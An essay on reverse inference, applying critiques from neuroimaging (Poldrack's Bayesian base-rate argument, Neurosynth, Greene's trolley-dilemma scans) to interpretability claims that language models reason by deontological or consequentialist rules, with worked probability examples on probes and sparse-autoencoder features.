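# Reverse inference about moral reasoning inside language models

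## What reverse inference is, and what it means to say a model reasons by a moral theory

Reverse inference is reasoning backwards from a signal inside a brain or a neural network to the mental process that supposedly produced it. The term comes from brain imaging, where the signal is usually activity in some region and the process is something such as fear, reward or language. Researchers who look inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now make the same kind of inference. Some conclude, for example, that a model makes moral judgments by applying rules of duty, or by adding up harms and benefits.

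Suppose a researcher gives a model a trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. The model answers that pushing would be wrong. Earlier work has attached English descriptions to thousands of units inside the model, and a unit labelled "ethical duties" is strongly active during the answer. The researcher concludes that the model reasoned deontologically, meaning that it based its verdict on what duty forbids rather than on which outcome would be best.

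The researcher may be right. But the unit might be active whenever a text contains words about obligation or reads like an ethics course exercise. It might also be active because the model is about to write a justification containing the word "duty", after another part of the network has already determined the verdict. The researcher would see the same active unit in each case.

### Inference backwards and forwards

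In a reverse inference, researchers find brain area Z active during a task, note that other studies found it active when people were supposedly engaged in process X, and conclude that the people doing this task were engaged in process X. Neuroscientists had been reasoning this way for years before Poldrack set out the steps and complained of an "epidemic" in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). As deductive logic, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet pavement that it has rained when a street cleaner may have wet it. The argument would be valid only if area Z were active when, and only when, process X was occurring. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on the legal and ethical uses of brain scans, gives the example of a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. The same pattern in someone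 new shows that they are anxious only if no other state produces it.

Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference. Scientists often form hypotheses by reasoning from an observation to a likely explanation. How strongly a reverse inference supports its conclusion is a question of probability.

The researcher with the trolley problem has followed the same steps. The "ethical duties" unit was labeled for its activity on passages about duty, and it was also active on this dilemma, so the researcher concludes that the model was applying duties. The label is the weak point, because whoever wrote it looked at texts that strongly activate the unit and may not have checked what else activates it.

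In forward inference, the experimenter manipulates a task or process and observes which internal signals change. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, a companion piece to Poldrack's, used this method to choose between theories. Suppose one theory implies that two conditions differ in some process, and a rival implies that they do not. Qualitatively different patterns of brain activity in the two conditions then count in favour of the theory that predicted a difference.

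Henson's example is recognition memory. People sometimes remember seeing a word, and sometimes only know that it is familiar. In a single-process theory, these experiences differ only in the strength of one kind of memory, while in a dual-process theory they involve two kinds. Henson's group found that a region in the posterior cingulate was more active for remembering and a region in the right frontal cortex was more active for knowing, which favoured the dual-process theory. The argument assumed only that one process does not use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment, so it did not depend on knowing what either region does.

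A follow-up experiment found that the frontal region was most active when people were unsure of their answers, whether the word was old or new. A defender of single-process memory could therefore keep the theory and add a separate step of checking doubtful answers. Henson accepts that a forward inference is only as good as the theories it compares.

To make a forward inference about the language model, a researcher might write pairs of dilemmas that have the same outcomes and differ only in whether the agent has made a promise, then find a unit whose activity changes with the promise. This is sound evidence about what affects the unit's activity. Someone makes a reverse inference if they then see the unit active on a new dilemma and conclude that the model is honoring a promise.

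### Two theories and two trolley cases

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they first specify which states of affairs are good in themselves, and then hold that the right choice is the one that brings about more of that good. In utilitarianism, the version that most studies of language models refer to, the good is welfare, totaled across people. Deontologists judge an act by duties, rules or rights, and not only by its results. On the most familiar deontological views, some choices are forbidden however good their effects, so a person may not commit one murder even to prevent five others from committing five.

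The usual way to tell the theories apart is to compare two cases that grew out of a puzzle by the philosopher Philippa Foot. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gave both cases their classic form. In one, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a footbridge into its path. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who later scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas, calls these the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Greene reports in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"* that most people approve of throwing the switch. Everyone Thomson asked about the footbridge case said that one may not push the man.

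In both cases, one person dies instead of five, so a utilitarian who looks only at the deaths will approve of both actions. A deontologist can approve of turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, but must explain the difference. Thomson's explanation is that the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat onto fewer people by turning a trolley, which in itself violates nobody's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge also redirects the threat, but shoving him violates his rights even if he comes to no harm. Another possible explanation is the Kantian principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means, since pushing the man uses him as a tool for stopping the trolley, while turning the trolley doesn't use the workman on the side track that way.

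Both principles fit the usual answers to the switch and footbridge cases. Thomson separates them with a third case, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the bystander needs the one workman's body to stop the trolley, just as the person on the footbridge needs the large man's. Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track can hardly matter so much, and she gives up the Kantian explanation. So even if we knew that a model followed a deontological rule, we could not tell which rule from its answers to the switch and footbridge cases.

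A refusal to push does not show that the judge is a deontologist either. Some consequentialists assess acts by rules and assess the rules by their results, and a rule against killing innocent people probably has very good results. A moral theory is also primarily an account of what makes acts right, and it leaves open how people should think when deciding. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) notes that maximising welfare may be a hard optimisation problem for which the other theories offer rules of thumb that are easier to apply. A convinced utilitarian might therefore make everyday decisions by applying rules.

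### Four claims in one sentence

"The model reasons deontologically" can mean at least four things. In the list below, "framework" means a moral theory that a model may represent or apply.

1. The model's verdicts fit the framework.
2. The model represents the framework, in the sense that its internal activity carries information about it.
3. That representation affects the verdict, so that changing it would change the answer.
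4. The model produces the verdict by a certain kind of computation: applying a rule, for a deontological process, or weighing outcomes, for a consequentialist one.

Only the claim about computation is a process claim. The researcher in the opening example made this claim, but based it on evidence that bears most directly on representation.

Verdicts that fit a moral theory are weak evidence that a model reasons by that theory. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, a model could refuse to push because it applies a rule against killing, or because it estimates that things would go badly if people pushed strangers off bridges. It could also be reproducing the usual answer because the case appeared many times in its training text. Poldrack notes in passing that reverse inference from behaviour has the same limits as reverse inference from brain activity.

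A capable model almost certainly represents deontology in some form, since otherwise it could not write a passable essay on Kant. Finding such a representation therefore tells us little about how the model makes moral judgments. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that an observer can decode from a network and information that the network uses. They cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Likewise, a model could contain information about duties without using it to reach a verdict.

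Suppose the researcher suppresses the "ethical duties" unit and the model changes its answer to "push". This shows that the unit affects the verdict, but Hu and colleagues draw a second distinction, between showing that a component is causally relevant and showing what role it plays. In one of their examples, a zebra finch's song breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain region of its brain, but birds recover their song after the region is permanently destroyed. The brief silencing had upset other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, the unit in the model might carry the output of a rule, set how heavily a killing counts in a weighing of harms, or help the model recognise that the question is a moral one. Suppressing it could flip the answer in any of these cases.

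Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and work out what would follow if they were right. In the footbridge case, researchers might predict that if the model applies a simple rule, some part of it identifies the act as a killing, the verdict follows from that, and the number of people on the track makes no difference. If the model weighs outcomes, some internal quantity should represent how each option turns out, the verdict should depend on comparing the two, and raising the number on the track from five to five thousand should shift the comparison. These predictions need care because many deontologists let a duty give way when enough lives are at stake. A model might also fit neither description, for example by counting a broken promise as one more negative factor among others. The process claim may not hold even for human beings. Hancox-Li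 and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, doubt that people who act morally do so by applying general moral theories.

### What researchers can observe and change inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, and nearly all the evidence about moral reasoning inside models comes from a few of its tools.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the channel that connects the layers. At each token, the stream is a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward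 block, which transforms the information at that token. Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can treat its final state as a sum and ask what each part of the model contributed.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. They might train one on the activations for a thousand texts about duties and a thousand about benefits, then test whether it can tell the two apart on new texts. If it can, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe detects a correlation, and may succeed on activations that have no causal connection with the model's output.

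A feature is a direction or unit in the space of activations to which somebody has given a human-readable description. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron is often active for several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: the network packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, by storing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum over a large dictionary of directions,

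activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where each f is a candidate feature, each a is its strength on the text at hand, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label. The "ethical duties" unit would have got its name in this way. Sharkey and colleagues insist that such a description is a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

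The remaining tools change the activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to shift the output, for instance to make a model talk more about duty. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the network, often by setting its activations to zero, much as a lesion disables part of a brain. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If researchers copy in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activations carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot show what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a city. Likewise, patching between a switch prompt and a footbridge prompt may locate what makes the two moral answers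 differ but miss everything the model does in both. In its review of the method, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that results also depend on how researchers build the prompts and measure the effect.

### The ETHICS benchmark

To look for a moral theory inside a model, researchers need texts sorted by theory. Several studies have taken theirs from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020 and that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin call probably the most-cited of its kind. It contains more than 130,000 examples in five categories: justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those on which people disagreed. They wanted clear-cut cases and deliberately avoided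 dilemmas, so the dataset contains nothing like the footbridge dilemma.

The deontology category has about 25,000 examples of two kinds. In the first, someone makes a request, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", and the model must say whether a reply is a reasonable excuse. It is reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs. In the second, a speaker names a role, such as high-school teacher, and the model must say whether a supposed responsibility belongs to it. A teacher's responsibilities include giving students feedback but not cooking them dinner.

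The utilitarianism category consists of about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which workers ranked by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a laundry pod that turns out to be sour. The model must assign each scenario a number, its utility, and give the more pleasant scenario the higher number. Since each ranking concerns the person in the scenario, the task does not require the model to weigh one person's welfare against another's, as a utilitarian must in the footbridge dilemma.

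Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin object that the items therefore do not measure adherence to the theories they are named after. Every serious moral theory has room for rules, character and pleasure. A rule utilitarian also follows rules, but justifies them differently from a deontologist, and no item about dog-walking tests that difference. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained in academic philosophy, also relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories named after theories. They disagreed with the official label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and judged that 18% of the deontology prompts required no ethics, only knowledge of what is physically impossible. A further 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts gave too little context.

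The objection to the category names seems right, though it applies more strongly to later uses of the dataset than to the original one. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models could predict widespread moral judgments, and drew on the theories partly to cover a wide range of morally relevant factors. The problem arises when a study takes the category names literally and looks for "deontology" and "utilitarianism" in a model's activations. The deontology category is full of requests, excuses and job descriptions, while the utilitarianism category is full of small pleasures and misfortunes. A probe could learn to separate them by subject matter and format, even in a model that had never computed a duty or a sum of welfare.

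## The probability argument from base rates and selectivity

An active signal is evidence for a process only if the signal is active more often when the process occurs than when it does not. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an active signal should change the probability that the process is occurring. Let X be a process, such as weighing outcomes, and let Z be activity in a brain region or in a feature of a language model. The prior, P(X), is the probability of the process before we observe the signal, and the posterior, P(X | Z), is its probability once we know the signal is active.

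By definition, the posterior is the share of cases with an active signal in which the process also occurs:

P(X | Z) = P(X and Z) / P(Z).

For the numerator, we take how often the process occurs and multiply by how often the signal is active when it does, which gives P(Z | X) P(X). The denominator has to include every case with an active signal, whether or not the process occurs. So

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)].

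Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Even though rain always comes with clouds, someone who predicted rain on every cloudy day would be wrong a third of the time.

If we write the same formula for "not X" and divide one by the other, the denominators cancel:

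P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)].

The odds of X after seeing the signal Z equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X). This ratio measures selectivity, and a ratio of 1 means that the signal provides no evidence about X. The earlier studies behind a typical reverse inference provide the numerator but not the denominator.

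People who warn against neglecting "the base rate" may mean either the base rate of the process, P(X), or the base rate of the signal, P(Z). Inferring a rare process requires strong evidence, which a signal that is active most of the time cannot provide. The share of a model's units that carry an ethical label is neither of these base rates and does not appear in the formula.

### Broca's area and language

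Poldrack applied the formula to the familiar inference that a person is using language when Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is active. The data came from BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. Poldrack counted the comparisons that reported activity within a cube of brain 20 millimetres wide, centred on a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed the sounds and meanings of words.

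| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). The likelihood ratio is about 2.26, which Poldrack gives as 2.3. Someone who thought beforehand that language was as likely as not should be 69% confident of it after seeing the activity. Bayesian statisticians commonly treat a ratio between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong.

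An even prior is higher than the database supports. Language comparisons made up 27% of it, and using that share as the prior lowers the posterior to 166 / (166 + 199), or 0.45. A randomly chosen comparison in which the region was active is therefore slightly more likely not to involve language. Poldrack points out that researchers generally use reverse inference for processes that their task does not directly manipulate, and the prior for those processes should be fairly low.

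Pessoa (2014) observes in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* that Broca's area was, if anything, a favourable test, because it has long been linked with language. Few inferences about emotion or moral judgment start from such a well-established link.

By the same counts, inactivity is only weak evidence against language. The region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons, and finding it inactive lowers the probability of language only from an even prior of 0.5 to 0.47. Similarly, researchers who conclude that a model ignored consequences because a "consequences" feature was inactive need to know how often that feature is inactive when the model does consider consequences.

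Selectivity improved when Poldrack shrank the region. The likelihood ratio was 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide and 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as brain atlases usually draw it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube. The improvement in smaller regions gives some reason to hope for better results in a language model, where a researcher can examine one feature at a time.

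### The same arithmetic for a language model

Suppose researchers have a feature labelled "consequences" and know in which cases the model weighs outcomes. The feature is active in 60% of those cases and in 12% of all others, so the likelihood ratio is 5, more than twice the ratio for Poldrack's 20-millimetre cube. If the prior probability that the model is weighing outcomes is 0.5, an active feature raises it to 0.83.

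Now suppose the model weighs outcomes in only 5% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it does so in 50, and the feature is active in 30 of them. The feature is also active in 12% of the other 950, which is 114 cases. The model weighs outcomes in only 30 of these 144 cases, so the posterior is 0.21. To reach 0.9 from the same prior, the researchers would need a likelihood ratio of 171. A feature that is active in 60% of the cases where the model weighs outcomes would have to be active in fewer than 0.4% of the cases where it doesn't.

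Nobody knows the right prior for a language model facing a dilemma. Poldrack notes that the prior always depends on the task, and that experimenters can raise it by choosing a task that probably engages the process and by collecting behavioural evidence. The researchers in the example might vary the number of people at risk and check whether the model's verdict changes. If it does, they have a reason, independent of the feature, to set the prior above 5%.

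The figure of 12% needs as much scrutiny as the prior. If the "other cases" are recipes, football reports and computer code, a feature for consequences would be expected to be mostly inactive. The researchers might instead use prompts that are full of words about harms, benefits and lives saved but require no weighing, such as a request to correct the spelling in a hospital's cost-benefit report. If the feature is active in 45% of these, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.33, and the posterior from an even prior falls from 0.83 to 0.57. With a prior of 0.05, the posterior would be less than 0.07.

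Both calculations use the same feature but different sets of cases without the process. Only the harder set resembles a trolley problem, which contains outcome vocabulary regardless of how the model reaches its answer.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran a test of this kind on features for reasoning. Researchers commonly find such features by comparing a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues did this in six open-weight models, comparing worked solutions to mathematics problems and general questions with web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they kept the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into the web text.

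Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. Those figures include small effects, but large effects alone accounted for 23% to 66% of features in the main experiments. For features that passed, Ma and colleagues had another language model search for counterexamples over up to ten rounds. It wrote non-reasoning text that strongly activated the feature, often using openers such as "Let's break down", and paraphrased worked solutions until the feature was nearly inactive. None of the 248 features examined this way passed this test.

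Ma and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders favour such cues because training penalises the use of many features at once. If worked solutions share one stable cue, such as the word "wait", but vary in many other ways, a single feature can capture the cue, while capturing the other variation would take many. In their simplified mathematical model, the part of this variation that the autoencoder retains shrinks exponentially as the variation's number of dimensions grows.

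The counterexamples refute the claim that one of these features is active when, and only when, a text contains reasoning. They don't establish the likelihood ratio, because a determined search may find three misleading texts for a feature that is reliable on nearly all others. The probability argument requires knowing how often the feature misleads on the kind of text we care about. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

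### Task labels and process labels

Poldrack asked whether activity in Broca's area implies that a person is processing language, but his table instead uses whether the database recorded the experiment as a language study. A volunteer in a memory experiment may silently repeat a list of words, which is language processing even though the experiment is recorded as a memory study. Volunteers in language experiments also pay attention, follow instructions and make decisions.

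Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, find this confusion between tasks and mental processes throughout the field. More than 1,800 papers in the PubMed database used the phrase "working memory task" in their title or abstract. The phrase implies that the task isolates a particular mental process, and Poldrack and Yarkoni suspect that most researchers who used it didn't notice they were making a theoretical claim. Making such a task harder may also upset some participants who do badly, so a region that responds to difficulty could be responding to distress. Selectivity for a task is therefore not the same as selectivity for a process. If the task labels are merely sloppy, the true likelihood ratio is probably higher than the measured one, but if the task reliably involves some other process, the measured ratio may be high because of that process.

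Studying a language model avoids several difficulties that neuroscientists face. Researchers can record every unit on millions of texts, without scanner noise or dependence on which experiments were published. They can measure a signal's base rate instead of estimating it, and if they doubt a comparison set, they can write a new one in an afternoon.

Researchers still have to label the texts, and those labels describe the task rather than the model's computation. Sorting a million prompts into "consequentialist" and "deontological" would give a very precise estimate of a feature's selectivity for the two kinds of prompt, but no number of prompts would make it an estimate of selectivity for two kinds of computation. The careful study by Ma and colleagues has the same limit. It sorts texts by whether they contain a worked solution, and a model reading a worked solution may not be doing any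 reasoning of its own.

Reverse inference is in one respect harder to apply to a network than to a brain. Neuroscientists can at least assume that people remember, feel pain and follow rules, even if they disagree about where one process ends and another begins. Sharkey and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that writes like a person uses similar cognitive processes to do so. They give the example of networks that predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which humans cannot do. If nothing inside the model corresponds to "weighing outcomes", then P(X) refers to nothing and cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

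### Comparing two named hypotheses

The philosopher Edouard Machery replied to Poldrack in 2014 by proposing to drop the prior. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Machery would state reverse inferences purely in terms of likelihoods. The researcher compares how probable the observed activity is under each of two hypotheses. This approach to statistics, called likelihoodism, attracts people because prior probabilities arguably lack an objective justification in typical cases, as *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* acknowledges. Two researchers who disagree about how often a model weighs outcomes can still agree that a signal is five times as probable when the model is weighing outcomes as when it is following rules.

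In *There and Up Again*, Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) also treat reverse inference as a choice between specific rival explanations, using the usual answers to the switch and footbridge dilemmas as their example. They compare two explanations in which people apply a rule of saving the most lives, but something blocks it in the footbridge case. The block is a second rule against using people as means in one explanation, and a negative emotion in the other. The two-rule explanation predicts extra activity during the footbridge dilemma in brain areas associated with abstract reasoning, while the emotional explanation predicts it in areas associated with negative emotion. Del Pinal and Nathan think Greene's brain scans favour the emotional explanation.

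Del Pinal and Nathan's argument requires activity in the emotional areas to be less probable if people are following two rules, even if those areas don't respond only to emotion. But they concede that breaking the rule against using people might also cause distress as a side effect. If it usually does, the likelihood ratio for the emotional areas is close to 1, and the argument depends on the reasoning areas not being more active in the footbridge case. How strong this evidence is depends on how often those areas fail to respond to a conflict of rules, and Broca's area failed to respond in four of five language comparisons. Besides the scans, Del Pinal and Nathan cite experiments on mood and on patients with brain damage.

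Comparing only two explanations also leaves out any others that could account for the feature's activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the "consequences" feature is active in 60% of cases when a model weighs outcomes, in 12% when it applies a rule, and in 90% when it reproduces a familiar discussion of the trolley problem, since such discussions dwell on the one life and the five. Finding the feature active then supports outcome-weighing over rule-following by five to one, but it also supports recall over outcome-weighing by three to two.

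Machery seems right that the signal itself contributes a likelihood comparison, and researchers would do well to report it. But people want to conclude that "the model weighed outcomes", which is a stronger claim than "the activity favours outcome-weighing over rule-following". To support the stronger claim, they also need to consider the other possible explanations and roughly how plausible each one was before they saw the activity.

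### Staying within one task

Florian Hutzler's reply was to calculate the probabilities within a single task. Across all tasks, activity in a region that responds to language, music and hand movements is a poor sign of language processing. But if we already know that someone is reading, we can rule out music and hand movements, and the same activity may be quite informative. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of inferring that a person is decoding written word forms from a pattern of activity during reading. Similarly, *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* reviews evidence that processing the sound of words and processing their meaning are consistently associated with different patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex.

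Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and disowned the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews. But he objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference in this way. They mostly resort to it when unexpected activity appears in an unfamiliar task, for which nobody has the task-specific figures.

Researchers who study language models could do better, because they can run one type of dilemma in thousands of versions. Restricting the analysis to one type of task, as Hutzler's method does, improves selectivity when most of the misleading activity comes from other tasks. With the invented "consequences" feature, however, it comes from the vocabulary of the dilemmas. Across all texts, the prior was 0.05, the likelihood ratio was 5 and the posterior was 0.21. Among dilemmas alone, the prior might rise to 0.5,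 but the ratio falls to 1.33 and the posterior is 0.57. The researchers end up more confident than before, mostly because knowing that the text was a dilemma had already raised the probability to 0.5.

Researchers would also need dilemmas in which they know what the model is doing. An experimenter who studies reading can ask people whether two words rhyme, which more or less forces them to think about sounds. The nearest equivalent would be to instruct a model to decide only by counting lives, then confirm that its answers match the count across many unusual numbers. This would give a reasonable estimate of how often the feature is active when the model counts lives on request, but researchers would still be assuming that the model does the same thing when nobody asks.

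### Large-scale decoding

The most ambitious reply used data from the whole literature to fill in the missing half of the likelihood ratio. Tal Yarkoni and colleagues built Neurosynth for this purpose and presented it in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). As Calzavarini and Cevolani describe it, the software extracts from each published article the brain locations reported as active and the terms that occur more than once per thousand words. For a term such as "pain", it calculates how often articles that use the term report activity at a location, and how often other articles do. It then applies Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 for every term. The database has grown to more than 14,000 studies.

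Poldrack (2011), in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, mapped the base rates of brain signals across 3,489 studies and found that some regions were active in more than 20% of them. By Bayes' rule, a signal with a base rate of 20% can multiply the probability of a process by at most five, even if the process activates the region every time. Such evidence could raise a prior of 0.05 to no more than 0.25.

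In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region that many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. Yarkoni objected in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), and said that activity in this region entitles us to conclude "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, one complaint was that Lieberman and Eisenberger mainly compared pain with just three other groups of terms, so pain may have come out ahead only because the alternatives were poor. Another was that they ranked the terms by Z-scores, which measure how sure we can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. The same mistake would be easy to make with a language model, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant over millions of texts.

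The even prior also matters here. Suppose the terms "pain" and "memory" each had a likelihood ratio of 4 at some location. Neurosynth would give both a posterior of 0.8. But "pain" occurs in 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in 16%, and using these shares as priors would give posteriors of 0.13 and 0.43. These shares aren't the right priors either, because they reflect how often scientists write about pain and memory.

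Calzavarini and Cevolani think Yarkoni is too pessimistic. They note that neuroscientists have never settled whether to judge a reverse inference by its posterior or by its Bayes factor, which here is the likelihood ratio. Within Neurosynth, both measures give the same ranking, because every term has an even prior and so the posterior rises and falls with the ratio. Outside it, the choice matters, because the posterior is how confident we should be that the process occurred, while the ratio is how much the scan should change that confidence. Neither measure fixes problems with the labels, which are less directly tied to mental processes in Neurosynth than in BrainMap because they record which words an article uses.

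Other researchers train classifiers to recognise whole patterns of activity, which can be much more selective than activity in a single region. In a 2013 study of pain by Tor Wager and colleagues, a classifier distinguished painful from merely warm stimuli with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity, a likelihood ratio of about 13. But classifiers this accurate usually work only in a narrow range of settings. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* found little evidence that classifiers of this kind generalise to new laboratories, experimental designs and groups of people.

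Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, raises an objection that would hold even if the classifiers generalised perfectly. He distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. A predictive inference needs only a reliable indicator of the process, as when a doctor diagnoses diabetes from a blood test. A functional inference adds the claim that the signal indicates the process because the region carries it out. Classifiers are built for prediction and use any signal that improves it. For example, a classifier may distinguish two mental tasks by activity in the motor cortex because the tasks require different button presses. Under some conditions, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a region that contains no information about the task as to a region that does, because the uninformative region helps cancel noise.

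Weiskopf also describes a study in which a classifier learned to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements using activity in part of the parietal lobe, with about 70% accuracy. The experimenters then applied it unchanged to people doing mental arithmetic, counting "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It was correct 61% of the time for addition and 49% for subtraction. They concluded that the region is involved in both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf sees the same problem here as before, because a pattern that indicates a rightward eye movement may equally indicate addition.

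Despite his objection, prediction can still help answer the question about language models. A reliable indicator would be enough to support the claim that a model weighed outcomes on a particular dilemma, whether or not the indicator took part in the weighing. But it is hard to show that an indicator is reliable. Wager's group could check their classifier against what people reported feeling. There is no accepted standard for outcome-weighing in a language model, and the model's own account of its reasoning is itself output that needs explaining. Without a standard, a classifier's accuracy measures only how well it predicts the labels on the prompts.

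Weiskopf would still use decoding as an early stage of research. If different classifiers, trained in different ways, keep picking out the same regions, and if activity there correlates with differences in behaviour, those regions are good places to look for a mechanism. Researchers then have to use other methods to find out what the regions do.

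## Brain-imaging and lesion studies of moral dilemmas

Neuroscientists tried to tell deontological from consequentialist reasoning in people long before anyone tried it with language models. They first asked why most people would throw the switch but would not push the man off the footbridge. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that people answer differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional response and the thought of hitting a switch does not. Calzavarini and Cevolani cite the study as a well-known case of reverse inference.

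### The scans of 2001 and 2004

Greene's group ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Participants read 60 dilemmas and judged each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate" while a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal". A dilemma counted as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and if that harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The personal set included the footbridge case, stealing one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included the switch case, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy expected to cause more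 deaths than its alternatives.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had associated with emotion. They produced less activity in parietal areas associated with working memory. These differences appeared in both experiments, but a difference in a third working-memory area, in the right frontal lobe, appeared only in the first.

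Greene and colleagues also predicted that people who approve of pushing the man would be slow to answer, because they would have to overcome an automatic emotional response against it. In the Stroop task, people are similarly slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they have to overcome their automatic reading of the word. In the second experiment, "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas were significantly slower than "inappropriate" ones. The other two kinds of dilemma showed no significant difference.

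The 2001 study was about emotion and made no general claim about moral theories. In *The Neural Bases of Cognitive Conflict and Control in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) compared brain activity in 41 participants during difficult personal dilemmas, which took longer to answer, and easy ones. In a typical difficult case, people must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding, including the baby. The difficult dilemmas produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, which other studies had associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control. Several frontal and parietal regions were also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer than when they rejected it. Greene and colleagues speculated that the long philosophical controversy over utilitarianism reflects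 a tension between competing subsystems in the brain.

### From regions to moral theories

The dual-process theory that grew out of these studies holds that deontological judgments are typically quick, intuitive and emotional, while consequentialist judgments typically come from slower, controlled reasoning. The route from the scans to the theory has five steps:

1. Some regions are more active during personal dilemmas than during impersonal ones.
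2. Other studies found those regions active during emotional tasks, so personal dilemmas engage emotion.
3. Different regions are more active when people give utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas.
4. Other studies found those regions active during reasoning and self-control, so the utilitarian answers come from controlled reasoning.
5. Refusing to push is a typical deontological judgment and approving is a typical consequentialist one, so what holds for these answers holds for deontological and consequentialist judgment in general.

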